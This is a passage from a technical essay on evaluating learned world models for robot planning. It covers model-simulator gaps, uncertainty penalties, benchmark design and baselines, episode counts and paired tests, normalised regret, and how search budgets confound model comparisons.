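Adversarial training narrowed the model-simulator gap and smoothed the optimization landscape, while online fine-tuning did neither. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data is not necessarily the cause of the gap, and that more data and computation alone won't make gradient-based planning viable.

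The result does count against unfamiliar states as the explanation, since the fine-tuning data came from the states the planner's plans had reached. But the test was light, because the PointMaze model trained for only one epoch with 500 corrected trajectories. A fine-tuned model has new errors that the next search can find, which is why Ross and Bagnell's method runs for many rounds. The corrected data also cover only finished plans, not the many action sequences the search evaluates along the way. Still, adding data did raise success on PointMaze by 20 points.

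The rough landscape can't explain the gap on its own either. Suppose the planner gets stuck at a predicted cost of 12, and the simulator also gives 12. The plan is poor, but the gap is zero. A gap appears only if the model is wrong about the plan, which happens when the planner settles in a dip that the simulator doesn't have. A landscape full of narrow false dips fits the evidence best. Gradient descent slides into them, while CEM's random samples mostly miss them and averaging its elites smooths out their effect. This would explain why CEM showed almost no gap on PointMaze, though it picks overrated plans in other settings. Adversarial training can't fully separate the explanations, because the changed inputs also expose the model to states that the recordings lack.

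The first version of the paper reached a different conclusion about online fine-tuning. It compared prediction error on planned trajectories with the error on expert ones, and reported that both methods could reverse the difference, although the result for online fine-tuning on PointMaze was inconclusive. The two versions measure different things. The model-simulator gap depends only on the final distance to the goal, which a model can still get wrong even if it predicts most steps of a planned trajectory better than before.

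Another way to deal with a rough landscape is to change the search instead of the model. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, the planner adjusts the intermediate states along with the actions, adds noise to those states, and modifies the gradients that pass through the model. The states only have to follow the model's dynamics approximately during this search, which is another reason to compute the imagined return from a fresh rollout of the final actions.

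### When a penalty closes the gap and lowers the return

Suppose a robot can move a block in three ways, and the model gives each plan a forecast and an uncertainty u:

| Plan | Real return | Forecast | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow push | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Fast push | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Flick | 0 | 14 | 8 |

The planner picks the plan with the highest forecast minus λu. As λ grows, its choice changes:

| λ | Chosen plan | Penalized forecast | Real return | Gap |
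|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flick | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 0.5 | Fast push | 10.5 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 1 | Fast push | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 1.5 | Fast push | 7.5 | 9 | −1.5 |
| 2.5 | Slow push | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The gap is zero at both λ = 1 and λ = 2.5, but the robot earns 9 in one case and 6 in the other. At λ = 1.5 the gap is negative and the robot still makes the best choice. Ha and Schmidhuber's best Doom controller also had a negative gap. A tester who picks λ by the size of the gap could end up with the slow push, so any report of the gap should also give the real return.

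The tester should also say whether the imagined return includes the penalty. At λ = 1 the model still predicts 12 for the fast push, and the gap is zero only because the planner subtracts 3. The gap without the penalty shows how wrong the model is about the chosen plan. To check whether the penalized forecast is safe to rely on, for instance when deciding between the plan and a trusted controller, the tester needs the gap with the penalty included.

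A gap can also shrink because the tester used a smaller search budget or, when the planning cost is computed in latent space, because the remedy changed the encoder. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same planner, budget, encoder and start states.

The opposite mistake is to reject a remedy because the gap stayed the same. On PointMaze, online fine-tuning raised gradient planning's success from 68% to 88% but left the gap unchanged. That gain calls for some caution, though, because replanning may have hidden a loss. In the first version of the paper, when the robot executed a single plan without replanning, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original, and CEM's success fell from 90% to 62%.

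Choosing λ or MOReL's threshold by real return requires real runs, which offline methods are supposed to avoid. These runs are easy to do in a simulator, and most published settings come from simulators. On a physical robot, it is safer to start with a large λ and lower it in steps, executing a few plans at each step, so that the robot tries the flick last. The tester can stop lowering λ when the real return starts to fall.

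## Choosing tasks, baselines and sample sizes for a planning benchmark

A planning benchmark compares world models from different developers, whereas tuning a planner only requires comparing settings of the same system. The benchmark can measure each model only as part of an agent whose other parts affect the score too. The results also depend on the tasks and the number of episodes.

### Proposing, predicting and revising

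Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *World-in-World*, built a benchmark for world models that generate images or video of what an agent would see next. The agent makes each decision in a loop:

1. A base policy looks at the current camera image and the goal, and proposes a few action plans. In most experiments this policy is Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text.
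2. An interface translates each plan into an input that the world model accepts, such as a text prompt, a camera path or a list of low-level actions.
3. The world model generates the images the agent would see if it followed each plan.
4. A revision policy, by default the same vision-language model, looks at the plans with their predicted images and picks one.
5. The agent executes all or part of that plan, receives a new real image and returns to step 1.

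The search is tiny next to CEM's, with two to five plans per decision. All four tasks run in simulators:

- In *active recognition*, the agent has to identify an object that is mostly hidden or visible only from an extreme angle, and it can move around to see more.
- In *image-goal navigation*, it has to get within half a metre of the spot where someone took a given photo.
- In *embodied question answering*, it explores a home to answer a question such as how many cushions are on the red sofa. Another language model grades the answer, on a scale that runs up to 100.
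- In *robotic manipulation*, an arm performs four tasks, including pushing buttons and sliding a block onto a coloured target.

The table gives success rates in percent, except for question answering, where it gives the average grade. "Without" is the base policy acting alone.

| Task and base policy | Episodes | Without | World models tested | Lowest with a model | Highest with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
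| Active recognition, Qwen | 551 | 50.3 | 18 | 55.4 | 64.8 |
| Image-goal navigation, Qwen | 144 | 35.4 | 17 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Question answering, Qwen | 184 | 45.7 | 16 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Manipulation, Qwen | 200 | 44.5 | 7 | 44.0 | 46.5 |
| Manipulation, diffusion policy | 150 | 24.0 | 2 | 38.0 | 44.7 |

Every model helped with recognition, but in recognition and question answering the agent also uses the generated images as evidence for its answer, so those gains don't measure planning alone. Manipulation with Qwen hardly improved, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of predicting contact and precise motion. Manipulation with the diffusion policy, which was trained on demonstrations, improved much more. That row leaves out cup stacking, which the policy couldn't learn reliably, so the two manipulation rows cover different tasks.

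Zhang and colleagues found that on active recognition, the visual quality of the generated images was a poor guide to success and controllability was a better one. They scored visual quality with automatic predictors of human preference. They define controllability as how well the predicted motion matches the intended action, and measure it by the perceptual similarity between the generated and true images, which makes it a form of prediction accuracy.

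Fine-tuning on 40,000 clips of recorded actions and the images that followed them also raised the scores of Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, from 58.3% to 62.6% on recognition and from 38.2% to 45.1% on navigation. Its larger successor, Wan2.2, reached 62.4% on recognition after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding action data is more effective than switching to a newer generator.

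The evidence that more data helps is weaker. Going from 400 clips to 80,000 raised Wan2.1's recognition rate from 60.3% to 63.3%, a difference of 17 episodes out of 551, and each rate has a standard error of about 2 points. More computation while the agent acts had a larger effect. When SVD, a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model, generated about 11 predictions per episode instead of 3, its success rate rose from 53.4% to 61.0%, a larger gain than the difference between most pairs of models in the benchmark.

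### Video quality and usefulness

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, measured video quality and usefulness separately for models of two-armed robot manipulation. They scored 14 models on 16 measures in six groups: visual quality, motion, consistency of objects and background, physics, 3D accuracy and controllability. After rescaling, the average of the 16 is a model's overall video score. Three further tests measure what the model is good for:

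- As a *data engine*, the world model generates videos of a task, and an inverse dynamics model, which infers actions from the model's internal features, adds the actions. A robot policy called π0.5 then trains on 25 of these synthetic trajectories.
- As a *policy evaluator*, the model simulates five policies of different strength, and a vision-language model judges whether each run succeeded. The resulting success rates should correlate with those from a physics simulator.
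- As an *action planner*, the model receives an instruction and the first image, the inverse dynamics model produces the actions, and the simulator executes them.

Six models took the first and third tests, on two tasks with 100 runs each. The table gives success rates in percent.

| World model | Data engine, bottle | Data engine, bell | Planner, bottle | Planner, bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie Envisioner | 7 | 21 | 10 | 20 |
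| TesserAct | 1 | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| RoboMaster | 7 | 68 | 8 | 20 |
| Vidar | 13 | 53 | 2 | 19 |
| WoW | 45 | 71 | 20 | 21 |
| Wan 2.2 | 15 | 41 | 12 | 20 |

TesserAct has the same two scores in both tests, which may be a copying error. For comparison, π0.5 trained on real data succeeded in 77% of runs on the bottle task and 66% on the bell task.

The overall video score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with performance as a data engine and only 0.360 with performance as a planner. Shang and colleagues take this as evidence of a gap between how good a model's videos look and how useful it is. The gap is plausible, but the last two correlations are very uncertain. If they rest on the six models in the table, the 95% interval around 0.360 runs from about −0.6 to 0.9. The data-engine and planning tests also omit Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, the two commercial generators whose videos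 people rated highest.

Models also rank differently across the functional tests. On the bell task, RoboMaster was nearly the best data engine, but as a planner it was level with four other models.

### The gain over the same agent without the model

The planner scores in *WorldArena* combine the quality of the world model with that of the inverse dynamics model. *World-in-World* has the same problem with its base policy, but it also reports the score of the base policy alone, so a reader can subtract it:

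gain = success of the agent with the world model − success of the same agent without it.

If a benchmark doesn't subtract the base policy's success rate from the agent's, a strong base policy can make a weak world model look good. If a policy succeeds 85% of the time and a useless world model picks at random among its proposals, the agent still scores about 85%. A good world model that raises a weak policy from 30% to 60% ranks lower, although only that model improves on its base policy.

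The gain also depends on the base policy. Zhang and colleagues tested SVD on image-goal navigation with three of them:

| Base policy | Success without the model | Success with SVD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple movement rules | 2.1% | 20.8% | 18.8 |
| InternVL3, a vision-language model | 13.2% | 41.0% | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.4% | 43.1% | 7.6 |

The same world model can raise success by 8 points or by 28, depending on the base policy it is paired with. The strongest policy leaves the least to correct, while the weakest proposes few plans worth choosing. Gains are therefore comparable only between models that ran with the same base policy. Ranking those models by gain gives the same order as ranking them by success, because the same baseline is subtracted from every score, but the gain also shows whether a model helps at all, and by how much.

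An agent's gain over the base policy includes the effect of everything else that changed when the world model was added. In *World-in-World*, the base policy decides once, while the agent with a world model considers several plans and then reviews them. Even the least successful model added 5 points on active recognition, and some of that gain may come from the review. A stricter baseline keeps the whole loop and replaces only the predictions, for example with copies of the current image or the output of an untrained predictor.

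*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* includes this control. Its agent uses π0, a policy that maps images and an instruction to actions, to propose eight action sequences, and a latent world model picks the one it predicts will come closest to a nearby subgoal. Across 16 simulated manipulation tasks, success rose from 65% to 77%. On a subset of seven tasks, an untrained predictor with the same proposals, subgoals and scoring rule did worse than π0 alone, so the gain comes from what the model has learned about dynamics. The learned model achieved 82% of the available gain, measured by letting the simulator make the choice instead. This percentage is easier to interpret than the raw gain, which can be small simply because the base policy leaves little room for improvement.

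Few benchmarks compare a direct policy with one that uses a world model. In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 benchmarks for robots, simulated agents and world models, and classified only 11 as explicitly making this comparison. They call *World-in-World* and *WorldArena* partial comparisons. The count of 11 seems too high, because it includes CoPhy, a 2019 test of predicting physical outcomes in which no robot acts, although the survey's own definition requires running both kinds of policy.

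### Tasks that can tell models apart

A task is useful for comparing models only if a better model would score higher on it. On the bell task in *WorldArena*, five of the six planners scored between 19% and 21%, with a standard error of 4 points, so their scores can't be used to rank them. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, π0 stayed near zero on tasks with new objects or new motions, with or without the world model, because there were no good proposals to select. On variants close to the training tasks, adding the world model raised success from 25% to 49%. If the base policy already succeeds in 96% of episodes, even a perfect model can add only 4 points.

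To find which tasks have room for improvement, a tester can run the base policy alone and then again with a simulator used to choose among its proposals. If the two scores are close, the task can't be used to measure what a world model adds to that policy. The baseline should come from runs separate from these pilot runs, because tasks chosen for the policy's low scores will include some where it was merely unlucky, and it would do better on those the second time even without a world model.

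The distance to the goal also matters. When a planner compares short rollouts with a distant goal image, the best first move may not bring the robot closer to the goal within the rollout. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* tested planning with five-step rollouts towards targets at different distances. With the true simulator as the predictor, success fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from 5 to 20 steps ahead. At 20 steps, the learned model reached 40%. On a benchmark with only distant goals, the learned model would have looked about as good as the true simulator.

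Goal distance can also change how models rank. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* reports closed-loop tests, again with five-step rollouts. A world model built on the image encoder DINOv2 did best when the goals were far away, while one built on the video encoder V-JEPA 2.1 did best when an expert demonstration supplied subgoals five steps ahead.

An expert needs 16 to 53 steps to complete the tasks in that study, so a benchmark that uses only the final goal mostly tests planning toward goals beyond the rollout. Nearby subgoals taken from an expert demonstration of the same episode raised success from 30% to 76%, but a deployed robot wouldn't have that demonstration. It is better to include goals within and beyond the planning horizon and report their results separately. Goals within the horizon test the model's predictions, and goals beyond it also test whether the planning cost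 still guides the planner toward the goal when the rollout ends far from it.

### What to hold equal

If the tests of two world models differ in anything besides the model, the effect of that difference will be wrongly attributed to the model. Some of these differences are easy to overlook.

**Training data.** Shang and colleagues fine-tuned every model with available training code on their robot videos, which excluded closed commercial models. Zhang and colleagues report results for most generators both before and after fine-tuning, so readers can compare the two groups separately. Their best recognition score comes from Runway Gen4, a commercial model they could test only without fine-tuning.

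**Inputs and action format.** A model that accepts low-level actions can receive a turn of exactly 22.5 degrees, while a text-driven generator receives a phrase describing the turn. This may be a fair test of the products as they exist, but a low score might reflect the translation into text rather than how well the model predicts changes in a scene. Two models in *World-in-World* also received true depth images from the simulator. The type of image given to the models can change the gap between their scores. On navigation, fine-tuned Wan2.1 beat fine-tuned SVD by 2 points when both received panoramas and by 10 points when both received only the front view.

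Each model should get the same number of attempts at tuning its planner settings, on episodes that the final test doesn't use. Reporting the best of many settings inflates the score, just as picking the best-looking checkpoint does. If 20 settings all have a true success rate of 70% and each is tested on 50 fresh episodes, the best score will exceed the true rate by about 12 points on average. A competing model run once with default settings doesn't get this inflation. Using one fixed setting for all models isn't neutral either if it is one model's default.

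**Compute.** Giving each model the same number of rollouts favours large models, because each of their rollouts uses more computation, while giving each the same time per decision favours small ones. A benchmark can report success at several time budgets to show whether the ranking changes. Any method that uses several models needs a baseline with the same compute. Lu and colleagues compared a planner that chooses by agreement among several checkpoints with a single checkpoint that scored three times as many samples. On Push-T, the combined planner scored 2.7 points higher, with an interval from 0.1 to 5.3. The benchmark also needs to fix the search budget and how often the planner replans.

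### How many episodes a comparison needs

An episode either succeeds or fails, so for a true success rate p, the rate measured over n independent episodes has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A success rate of 70% measured over 50 episodes has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 83%.

Comparing two models is harder because both rates are noisy. Suppose the models' true success rates are p₁ and p₂, and each runs on its own n episodes. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, counting errors in both directions, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of episodes per model is then

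n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, called the *power* of the test. For 70% against 75%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3975/0.0025 ≈ 1,250.

| True success rates | Episodes per model |
|---|---|
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 70% and 85% | 120 |
| 70% and 90% | 60 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed. With 50 episodes per model, a common choice in the studies above, a tester can reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more at this level.

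The formula assumes independent episodes, but episodes in the same scene are often similar. The 551 recognition episodes in *World-in-World* come from 29 scenes, about 19 per scene. If outcomes in the same scene have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + 18 × 0.05 = 1.9, so the 551 episodes are as informative as about 290 independent ones. Spreading the same number of episodes over more scenes would give a more precise estimate.

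Running more models on the same episodes doesn't add independent episodes. For each task, Min and colleagues ran 13 models on 256 episodes, which is 3,328 runs but only 256 different situations. They averaged the results of their three training initializations within each episode before comparing methods, so that the analysis counted each episode once.

### Running both models on the same episodes

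Much of the noise comes from differences in the situations each model happens to face. If model A gets more of the hard layouts, such as those with the block in a corner, it will look worse than it is. Testers can remove this noise by giving both models the same start states and goals. Min and colleagues' audits confirmed that every model had received identical start states, images and goals. On a physical robot, testers can mark the object positions on the table and alternate between the models, so that changes in lighting or wear affect both equally.

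Suppose two models run on the same 50 layouts:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 32 | 3 |
| **A fails** | 8 | 7 |

Model A succeeds in 35 episodes and B in 40. The 39 episodes where both succeed or both fail don't help to tell the models apart. Of the 11 others, B wins 8 and A wins 3. If the models were equally good, each of these 11 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3, in either direction, is

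2 × (1 + 11 + 55 + 165)/2¹¹ ≈ 0.23.

A lead of 10 points is therefore weak evidence here. This calculation is called the exact McNemar test or a sign test. Unlike the standard error formula, it doesn't rely on a normal approximation, so it also works for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%.

Fewer than six disagreements can never reach the 5% level, because a 5 to 0 split gives a p-value of 0.0625 and a 6 to 0 split gives 0.031. We can therefore check some published results from their totals alone. In *World-in-World*, the best world model raised Qwen's manipulation successes from 89 to 93 out of 200. Even if the model never turned a success into a failure, the split would be 4 to 0 and the p-value 0.125, so the benchmark hasn't established that any of its world models helps Qwen with manipulation.

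Pairing can also reveal a difference that separate samples would leave in doubt. Zhang and Li compared two ways of planning with one model on Push-T. One succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes and the other in 52. Treating these as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.03. They report 0.0039, which is what the paired test gives if 27 episodes succeeded only with the first method and 9 only with the second. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* gives the counts. A planner with 30-step rollouts succeeded in 70 episodes only when it replanned from real observations, and in 20 only when it planned from its own predictions. Publishing these counts lets readers run the test themselves.

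How much pairing saves depends on how often the two models disagree. To detect a 5-point difference between 70% and 75% with the same power as before, a tester needs:

| Episodes in which exactly one model succeeds | Paired episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 40% (outcomes unrelated) | 1,250 |
| 15% | 470 |
| 10% | 310 |

Pairing greatly reduces the number of episodes needed when success depends mostly on how hard the layout is, because the models will then agree on most episodes. It doesn't reduce the number when success depends mostly on chance within each run. A pilot with a few dozen paired episodes gives a rough estimate of how often the models disagree, and it's safer to plan for a somewhat higher rate.

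Comparing many models raises the chance that some difference looks real by accident. Min and colleagues planned eight comparisons before looking at the results, so they divided the 5% error rate by eight and used 99.375% intervals. All eight intervals included zero. This stricter level requires about 60% more episodes for the same power, so it helps to decide beforehand which few comparisons matter. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two methods are equally good, because it may also include a difference large enough to matter. To claim that two models perform the same, a tester has to set the largest difference that counts as the same and run enough episodes to rule out anything larger.

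## Separating the world model from its planner

Enough paired episodes can show that one agent succeeds more often than another, but not that its world model is the reason. In a goal-image planner, the predictor turns each candidate action sequence into a predicted latent, and the planning cost scores that latent. The search decides which sequences are scored. Replanning can let the robot recover from a bad choice, and in some systems a learned policy proposes the search's starting actions. *VIScore* adds another factor, the task's tolerance, which is how close to the goal counts as success. Changing the cost, search, replanning, proposal policy or tolerance can change the success rate while the model's weights stay the same.

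Jia and colleagues ran two released models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, on the same 96 Push-T episodes with three searches. Terver and colleagues built JEPA-WM on the same frozen image encoder as DINO-WM, but with a different predictor. The searches were CEM; iCEM, a variant that scores just as many action sequences but returns the best-scoring one from any round; and iCEM combined with a method called Expand. The table shows the number of successful episodes.

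| Search | DINO-WM | JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 62 | 68 |
| iCEM | 71 | 78 |
| iCEM with Expand | 82 | 87 |

JEPA-WM is ahead in every row. But a paper that gave DINO-WM the best search and JEPA-WM plain CEM would report 82 for DINO-WM and 68 for JEPA-WM, reversing the ranking. Switching between CEM and gradient-based planning could also reverse a ranking, since it moved success by as much as 24 points in tests by Agrawal and colleagues.

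### Normalised regret

Zhang and Li measured how well the planning cost chooses, separately from how often the planner succeeds. They took the released JEPA-WM and DINO-WM models, left the weights alone, and used 144 episodes on each of four simulated tasks. In PointMaze a ball has to reach a goal in a U-shaped maze, and in Wall an agent has to pass through a door into the next room. The other two tasks were Push-T and a MetaWorld task in which a robot arm reaches past a wall. (They tested only JEPA-WM on MetaWorld.)

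At the start of each episode they collected four pools of 64 candidate action sequences: samples from CEM's last round, samples from its first round, recorded sequences from similar starting positions, and scripted sequences such as constant or random actions. They executed every candidate from the same start state. A candidate's true cost J is its distance from the goal, as measured by the task's success test, divided by the largest distance that still counts as success, so a candidate succeeds when J is below 1.

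In episode i, let ĉ_i be the candidate with the lowest planning cost, J*_i the lowest true cost in the pool, and J̄_i the average true cost. The normalised regret is

NR = Σ_i (J_i(ĉ_i) − J*_i) / Σ_i (J̄_i − J*_i).

The top line is the regret of the planner's choice and the bottom line is the average regret of a random choice. Zero means that the planner always picks the best candidate, and 1 means that it does no better than chance. Take two episodes with four candidates each:

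| | True costs in the pool | True cost of the chosen one | Regret | Average regret of a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Episode 2 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The normalised regret is 1.4/1.7 ≈ 0.82. In episode 2 the planner chose the worst candidate, but this adds little regret because the candidates were nearly equal. Averaging the episodes' separate ratios, 0.67 and 2.0, would give 1.33 and make the planner look worse than chance. Normalised regret also doesn't count successes. In both episodes the pool contained a candidate that succeeds, but the planner chose one that fails.

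The results for JEPA-WM were:

| Task | CEM's last round | CEM's first round | Recorded actions | Scripted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| MetaWorld | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.99 | 0.25 |

On PointMaze, Push-T and Wall, selecting candidates by planning cost beat chance in every pool, and the figures for DINO-WM were similar. The pool from the last round is the hardest because the search has already removed the candidates that are easy to identify as bad from their planning cost. On MetaWorld, at least one recorded sequence reached the goal in 26% of episodes, but the planner's top choice never did.

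Ranking the last round by the latent distance from the real outcomes to the goal barely helped on Push-T, but it cut regret on PointMaze from 0.61 to 0.06, so the regret there came mainly from the predictor. As a check, Zhang and Li ranked the real outcomes by distance to the previous episode's goal instead. Last-round regret rose above 1 on Push-T, PointMaze and Wall, as expected if the ranking depends on the goal.

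Normalised regret depends on the pool of candidates as well as the model. In a separate test, Zhang and Li had JEPA-WM rank scripted pushes and arm movements, and used a somewhat different true cost. On Push-T, the model's top-ranked candidate was the best one in 2.4% of start states, compared with 5.8% for a random pick. On MetaWorld, the top-ranked candidate was never the best in 750 start states, and in 745 of them it was one that held the gripper still or moved at random. Because the candidates and the true cost both changed, the test doesn't show which of them made the ranking so much worse.

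### Search budget and replanning

Zhang and Li then ran the planner on three of the tasks with two search budgets, scoring either 320 sequences per plan or 9,000, the number used in the released code. The robot either executed one plan to the end of the 30-step episode or replanned every five steps. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Model | One plan, small search | One plan, released search | Replanning, small search | Replanning, released search |
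|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | JEPA-WM | 61.8 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 91.0 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 56.9 | 75.0 | 82.6 | 85.4 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 12.5 | 67.4 | 36.1 | 68.1 |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 16.7 | 61.8 | 41.0 | 68.8 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 27.1 | 73.6 | 54.9 | 87.5 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 16.0 | 64.6 | 31.9 | 72.9 |

On Push-T, JEPA-WM's success rate ranges from 12.5% to 68.1% depending on the planner settings, while the two models never differ by more than 6 percentage points under the same settings.

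With a single plan on Push-T, DINO-WM leads 16.7% to 12.5% at the small budget and trails 61.8% to 67.4% at the released one. However, 144 episodes are too few to show that the ranking depends on the search budget. The gap is 6 episodes at the small budget and 8 at the released one, each about one standard error if we treat the runs as separate samples. The reversal is a shift of about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 7.

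Because both models faced the same episodes, a paired test could be more sensitive, but the totals make a significant result unlikely. DINO-WM's 6-episode lead is significant at the 5% level only if JEPA-WM never succeeded where DINO-WM failed, since a 7-to-1 split of the episodes that only one model solved gives p = 0.07. JEPA-WM's 8-episode lead is significant only if DINO-WM alone succeeded in at most two episodes. Different models usually disagree far more often than that. Confirming either lead with separate samples would take about 1,100 episodes per model.

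On Wall, JEPA-WM is clearly better at both search budgets when the robot replans, but its lead is 23 points with the small search and 15 with the released one. The size of the gap therefore depends on the planner's settings as well as the models, even when the ranking stays the same.

Replanning raised JEPA-WM's success on PointMaze from 77.1% to 91.0% at the released budget, but on Push-T by only 0.7 points. At the small budget it helped a great deal on both. However, a robot that replans six times also searches six times, so it gets more search as well as new observations. At the small budget it scores 1,920 sequences per episode instead of 320. The extra search can't explain the gain on PointMaze, where replanning with 1,920 sequences beat a single plan chosen from 9,000. When Zhang and Li gave a single plan the same 1,920 sequences on Push-T, it beat replanning by 70 successes to 52 (the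 result used earlier to illustrate the paired test), so extra search can explain the gain there. New observations brought no benefit on Push-T, at least at this budget.

The planning horizon also confounds the evaluation of a world model. Vesessook and Yang describe a mismatch between the step the planner scores and the prefix of the plan it executes, which can make a sound model look bad. Scoring at the end of the prefix fixed planning on Push-T and TwoRoom. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* found that a horizon shorter than the distance to the goal can limit planning even with a perfect simulator.

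### What the search has already settled

Executing every candidate in the final round also shows how much the final choice among them matters. The table below gives results for JEPA-WM with a single plan. Its figures are percentages of the 144 episodes, except in the right-hand column, which gives the average success rate of a randomly drawn candidate.

| Task and search | Some candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate succeeds | Random candidate succeeds |
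|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
| PointMaze, released | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Push-T, small | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| Push-T, released | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

After the small search, the top-scored candidate is far better than a random one. After the released search, the two succeed about equally often, with success rates within 3 points of each other for both models on all three tasks.

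The planning cost still contributes to a wide search, during which CEM uses it to select elites 30 times. On Push-T, a first round of 64 samples contained a successful sequence in only 4.2% of episodes, so the cost must have guided the search most of the way. By the last round, the candidates often differ little in outcome. On Push-T, JEPA-WM's final candidates all succeeded or all failed in 130 of the 144 episodes. On PointMaze and Wall, some succeeded and others failed in more than half of the episodes, but even in those episodes the top-scored candidate did about as well as a random one. The success rate doesn't show how reliably the cost picks one candidate over another. With replanning, JEPA-WM succeeds on PointMaze in about 90% of episodes at both budgets, yet in the small search's final rounds the planning cost misses more than a third of the available successes.

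Zhang and Li trained two replacement planning costs, and neither raised the success rate. On PointMaze, a network that estimates the number of frames between two states reduced the average regret on a fixed pool from 2.64 to 1.33. Using it to choose among the planner's candidates gave 28 successes in 48 episodes, against 33 for the original cost. The true cost on the fixed pool included the ball's velocity, while the success test checks only its position. In most of the episodes that the new cost lost, its plan did end closer to the goal when velocity was included.

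On Push-T, the other replacement gained about half of the extra reward that always choosing the best candidate would have given, but none of the 48 episodes succeeded with or without it. Success required the block to cover 95% of the target, and none of the candidates the replacement trained on came that close.

### How much search a model needs

If the right planning budget differs between models and tasks, giving every model the same budget favours some of them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, propose a way to find a smaller budget for each model and task. They compare the smaller budget with the full one, usually 9,000 sequences per plan, on the same development episodes. An episode is *broken* if only the full search succeeds and *rescued* if only the smaller one does. They use these two counts and a Bayesian model with a weak prior to compute the probability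 that the smaller budget lowers the true success rate by at most 2 percentage points.

The procedure starts at the smallest budget, 300 sequences for the CEM planners. It checks the probability after 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 episodes and accepts the budget if the probability reaches 0.95. If the probability of a larger loss reaches 0.95, or the episodes run out, it moves to the next larger budget. The table shows four budgets for PRISM, one of the five models, on a task in which a robot moves a cube. The full search succeeded in 85 of the same 100 episodes.

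| Sequences per plan | Successes | Rescued | Broken | Probability of losing at most 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83 | 10 | 12 | 0.50 |
| 600 | 92 | 13 | 6 | 0.98 |
| 1,200 | 89 | 12 | 8 | 0.91 |
| 2,400 | 91 | 10 | 4 | 0.98 |

With 300 sequences, the measured loss is exactly 2 points, so a tester who looked only at success rates would accept that setting. The paired counts show that the true loss is about as likely to be above 2 points as below it. The procedure rejected 300 sequences after 20 episodes and accepted 600.

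Across 16 pairs of model and task, the accepted budgets ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full search and averaged 30%. On 100 new episodes per pair, 14 of the 16 pairs scored within 2 points of the full search or beat it. The worst pair, Fast-LeWM on Push-T, scored 6 points lower.

The early stopping is a weakness. In two runs with PRISM on Push-T, the procedure accepted a budget after 20 episodes with a probability of 0.956. Under the prior Li and colleagues used, two rescued episodes and none broken are enough to produce that value. Over all 100 episodes, the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.80. The two runs also accepted quite different budgets, 3,300 and 1,800. The procedure can test up to 29 smaller budgets, with several looks at each, so some will pass by luck, and Li and colleagues say that the probability isn't a guarantee over the whole sequence of tests. The evaluation on new episodes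 is therefore essential, and a tester could also require at least, say, 60 episodes before accepting any budget.

Calibration can change how models compare. On Push-T with the full search, Fast-LeWM succeeded in 95 of 100 new episodes and LeWM (the LeWorldModel of earlier sections) in 85. With their calibrated budgets, they succeeded in 89 and 88, respectively.

### Fixing the planner first

The design study behind JEPA-WM faced the same problem, since it compared encoders, predictors and training methods by planning success. Terver and colleagues chose the planner first. They tested CEM, plain gradient descent, the gradient optimizer Adam and NeverGrad, a library that chooses a search method automatically. They averaged the results over all the models so the choice didn't favour any one of them. CEM with squared latent distance was best overall, and they used it on every task afterwards,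 although Adam did better on MetaWorld.

With this planner, the final JEPA-WM beat DINO-WM on all eight tasks. It scored 78.8% to DINO-WM's 64.1% on Wall and 70.2% to 66.0% on Push-T, where the reported error margins were 2.8 and 4.7 points. Zhang and Li's independent runs are consistent with these results. They found a clear lead on Wall but could not establish one on Push-T.

Using the same planner for every world model makes a comparison cleaner, but the results still depend on that planner. In simulation, larger encoders and deeper predictors did not improve success. Terver and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the tasks may be too easy to need a larger model, the larger models may have had too little training, or a larger latent space may be harder to search. Only the last concerns the planner. Ranking a fixed pool of candidates needs no search, so if a larger model ranked the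 pool better but planned no better, that would suggest the larger latent space is harder to search.

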